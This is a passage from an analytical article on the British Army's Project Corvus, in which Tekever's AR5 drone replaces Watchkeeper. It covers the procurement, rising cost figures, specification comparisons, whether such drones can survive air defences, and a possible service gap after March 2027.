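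The award notice, which the procurement website Stotles has republished as *Project Corvus*, explains the choice of Tekever. Its bid was the only one that was complete and affordable, showed that the company could deliver the first task line, and supported every technical answer with detailed evidence. But it was one of the eight bids that did not meet every requirement, and the notice does not list its shortcomings.

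Molinelli writes that some companies dropped out because they could see early on that the requirement heavily favoured one candidate. He does not name the candidate. No bid complied with the requirement, which would be odd if the Ministry had written it around one product.

The Ministry of Defence announced its choice of replacement on 25 July 2026 and the contract on 16 September. According to its *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026), the first order is for six aircraft, and the total could rise to 24 by 2029. Tekever will build them at a new factory in Swindon.

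The published costs of Corvus have risen, but they cover different things:

| When | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | £130m | Estimated value, excluding VAT | Defence Equipment and Support |
| February 2026 | £185m | Project cost, before wider investment decisions | Pollard |
| August 2026 | £220m | Value in the notice of the direct award | Stotles |
| September 2026 | Up to £400m | Contract with Tekever, over ten years | Ministry of Defence |
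| 2026 | £450m | Planned Corvus spending from 2026/27 to 2029/30, in the Defence Investment Plan | Molinelli |

Janes said the original £130m covered five years, or £26m a year, compared with up to £40m a year under the ten-year contract. Some of that increase may pay for more aircraft, because the first requirement specified two task lines but not a fleet of 24. Molinelli rightly complains that the Ministry has not made clear what each total includes.

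The AR5 is a smaller aircraft than Watchkeeper with a longer reach:

| | Watchkeeper | AR5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | Just under 11 metres | 7.3 metres |
| Maximum take-off weight | 500 kg | 180 kg |
| Engines | One | Two |
| Endurance | 14 to 16 hours | 20 hours, according to Tekever |
| Control | Direct radio link, to about 140 km | Can be flown entirely beyond the range of a direct link |

Most of the AR5 figures come from Molinelli. Even flying for 20 hours at a time, one aircraft cannot provide 24-hour surveillance, so each task line will need at least two taking turns. The first six aircraft would allow three for each of the two original task lines, including any under repair.

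### What the Ministry is doing differently

The Ministry ordered its whole Watchkeeper fleet at once, before Thales had developed the aircraft. This time it is starting with six AR5s, a drone that Ukraine has used in war and the Home Office has flown over the Channel. If the AR5 disappoints, the Ministry will be left with fewer aircraft. TEKEVER (2026) also promises to upgrade the drone continuously in response to lessons from the battlefield.

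Like Watchkeeper, the AR5 is a foreign design that the Ministry wanted built in Britain. Shephard's *British Army's Project Corvus selection highlights new era of drone sovereignty* links the AR5 decision to a wider move towards domestic production, but the Ministry had the same aim two decades ago. The Ministry will again depend on one company for the aircraft and their support, and this time it chose that company without a successful competition. David C's complaint that DE&S did not press Thales on price is therefore relevant to the AR5 too.

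The AR5 could also face restrictions like those on Watchkeeper flights in Britain. If the Army cannot show that the AR5 is safe in shared airspace, its crews could again have to train abroad. In its May 2025 answers to industry on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, the Ministry said it had set no minimum requirement for a system to detect and avoid other aircraft, although it would consider one as part of the safety case. The Home Office flights are encouraging, but they were over the sea, and training areas on land are closer to towns and other air traffic.

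Ministers have mostly cited Ukraine as their source of lessons. They have come closest to criticising Watchkeeper's record in the July press release *Fleet of spy drones to equip British soldiers and back jobs*, which promises that the AR5 will be significantly more reliable. Robert Tollast, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), cites Watchkeeper more directly in RUSI's *Replacing Watchkeeper* (2025), as a warning that support can push a drone's cost well above the first estimate.

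### Can a drone like this survive?

Tollast objects mainly to the Army replacing Watchkeeper with a similar drone. Medium-altitude, long-endurance drones fly slowly within range of air defences. Yemen's Houthis had shot down at least 15 American Reapers since late 2023, and Israel had lost Hermes 450s over Lebanon. Ukraine's Bayraktar TB2s carried out successful strikes for a few days in 2022 before Russia destroyed nearly all of them. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, had argued that the war in Ukraine showed such drones could not survive, which makes it harder to justify buying another.

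One answer is to use drones cheap enough to lose. Tollast cites assessments from Ukraine that put the price limit for such a surveillance drone at about $200,000, or £150,000. The AR5 is likely to cost far more. Even if only a tenth of the £400m went on the aircraft, each of the 24 would cost nearly £1.7m. Tollast suggests satellites, high-altitude balloons and tethered airships as alternatives.

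The Ministry replies that the AR5 is "proven in Ukraine". Its use there shows that a drone of this kind can still be useful in a war with Russia, but the Ministry has not said how close to Russian air defences it flew or how many Ukraine lost. Tollast was also writing before the Army chose the AR5, which is much lighter than Watchkeeper, and he accepts that the Army urgently needs to find targets more than 50 kilometres behind the front. Satellite images often arrive too late to hit moving targets. The AR5 could be useful over the Channel or against an enemy with few air defences, but the case for it is much weaker in the large-scale war that the Army gives as a reason for buying it.

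### A possible gap after March 2027

In February 2026 Pollard told Parliament, in *Unmanned Air Systems*, that Corvus would arrive in November, four months before Watchkeeper's retirement. He also expected to choose a supplier by April, but the Ministry did not do so until July, when it said only that the AR5 would begin entering service "later this year". The Ministry gave no in-service date when it signed the contract in September, as the defence news site Großwald pointed out in *UK Awards Tekever AR5 Contract to Replace Watchkeeper* (2026).

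In the latest news of the AR5, Allison (2026) reported on 15 November, in *New surveillance drone lands on HMS Queen Elizabeth*, that one had flown from Portugal to the aircraft carrier and back in a naval trial. The article described the type as still "being bought" for the Army. Molinelli presumes that the Army will have its first six by the end of March 2027.

Even if the AR5s arrive on time, the Army will need trained crews and permission to fly before it can use them, and both took years for Watchkeeper. The AR5 should be quicker because it is a finished aircraft that operators already fly, but six months from contract to a working unit is a tight schedule. If the Army misses it, the Ministry can pay to keep Watchkeeper for longer or go without a drone of this type for a while. The Army would probably lose little surveillance during a short gap, given how few hours Watchkeeper flew in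 the years for which figures exist. The gap would do more harm to 47th Regiment, whose pilots need an aircraft to fly to keep their skills.
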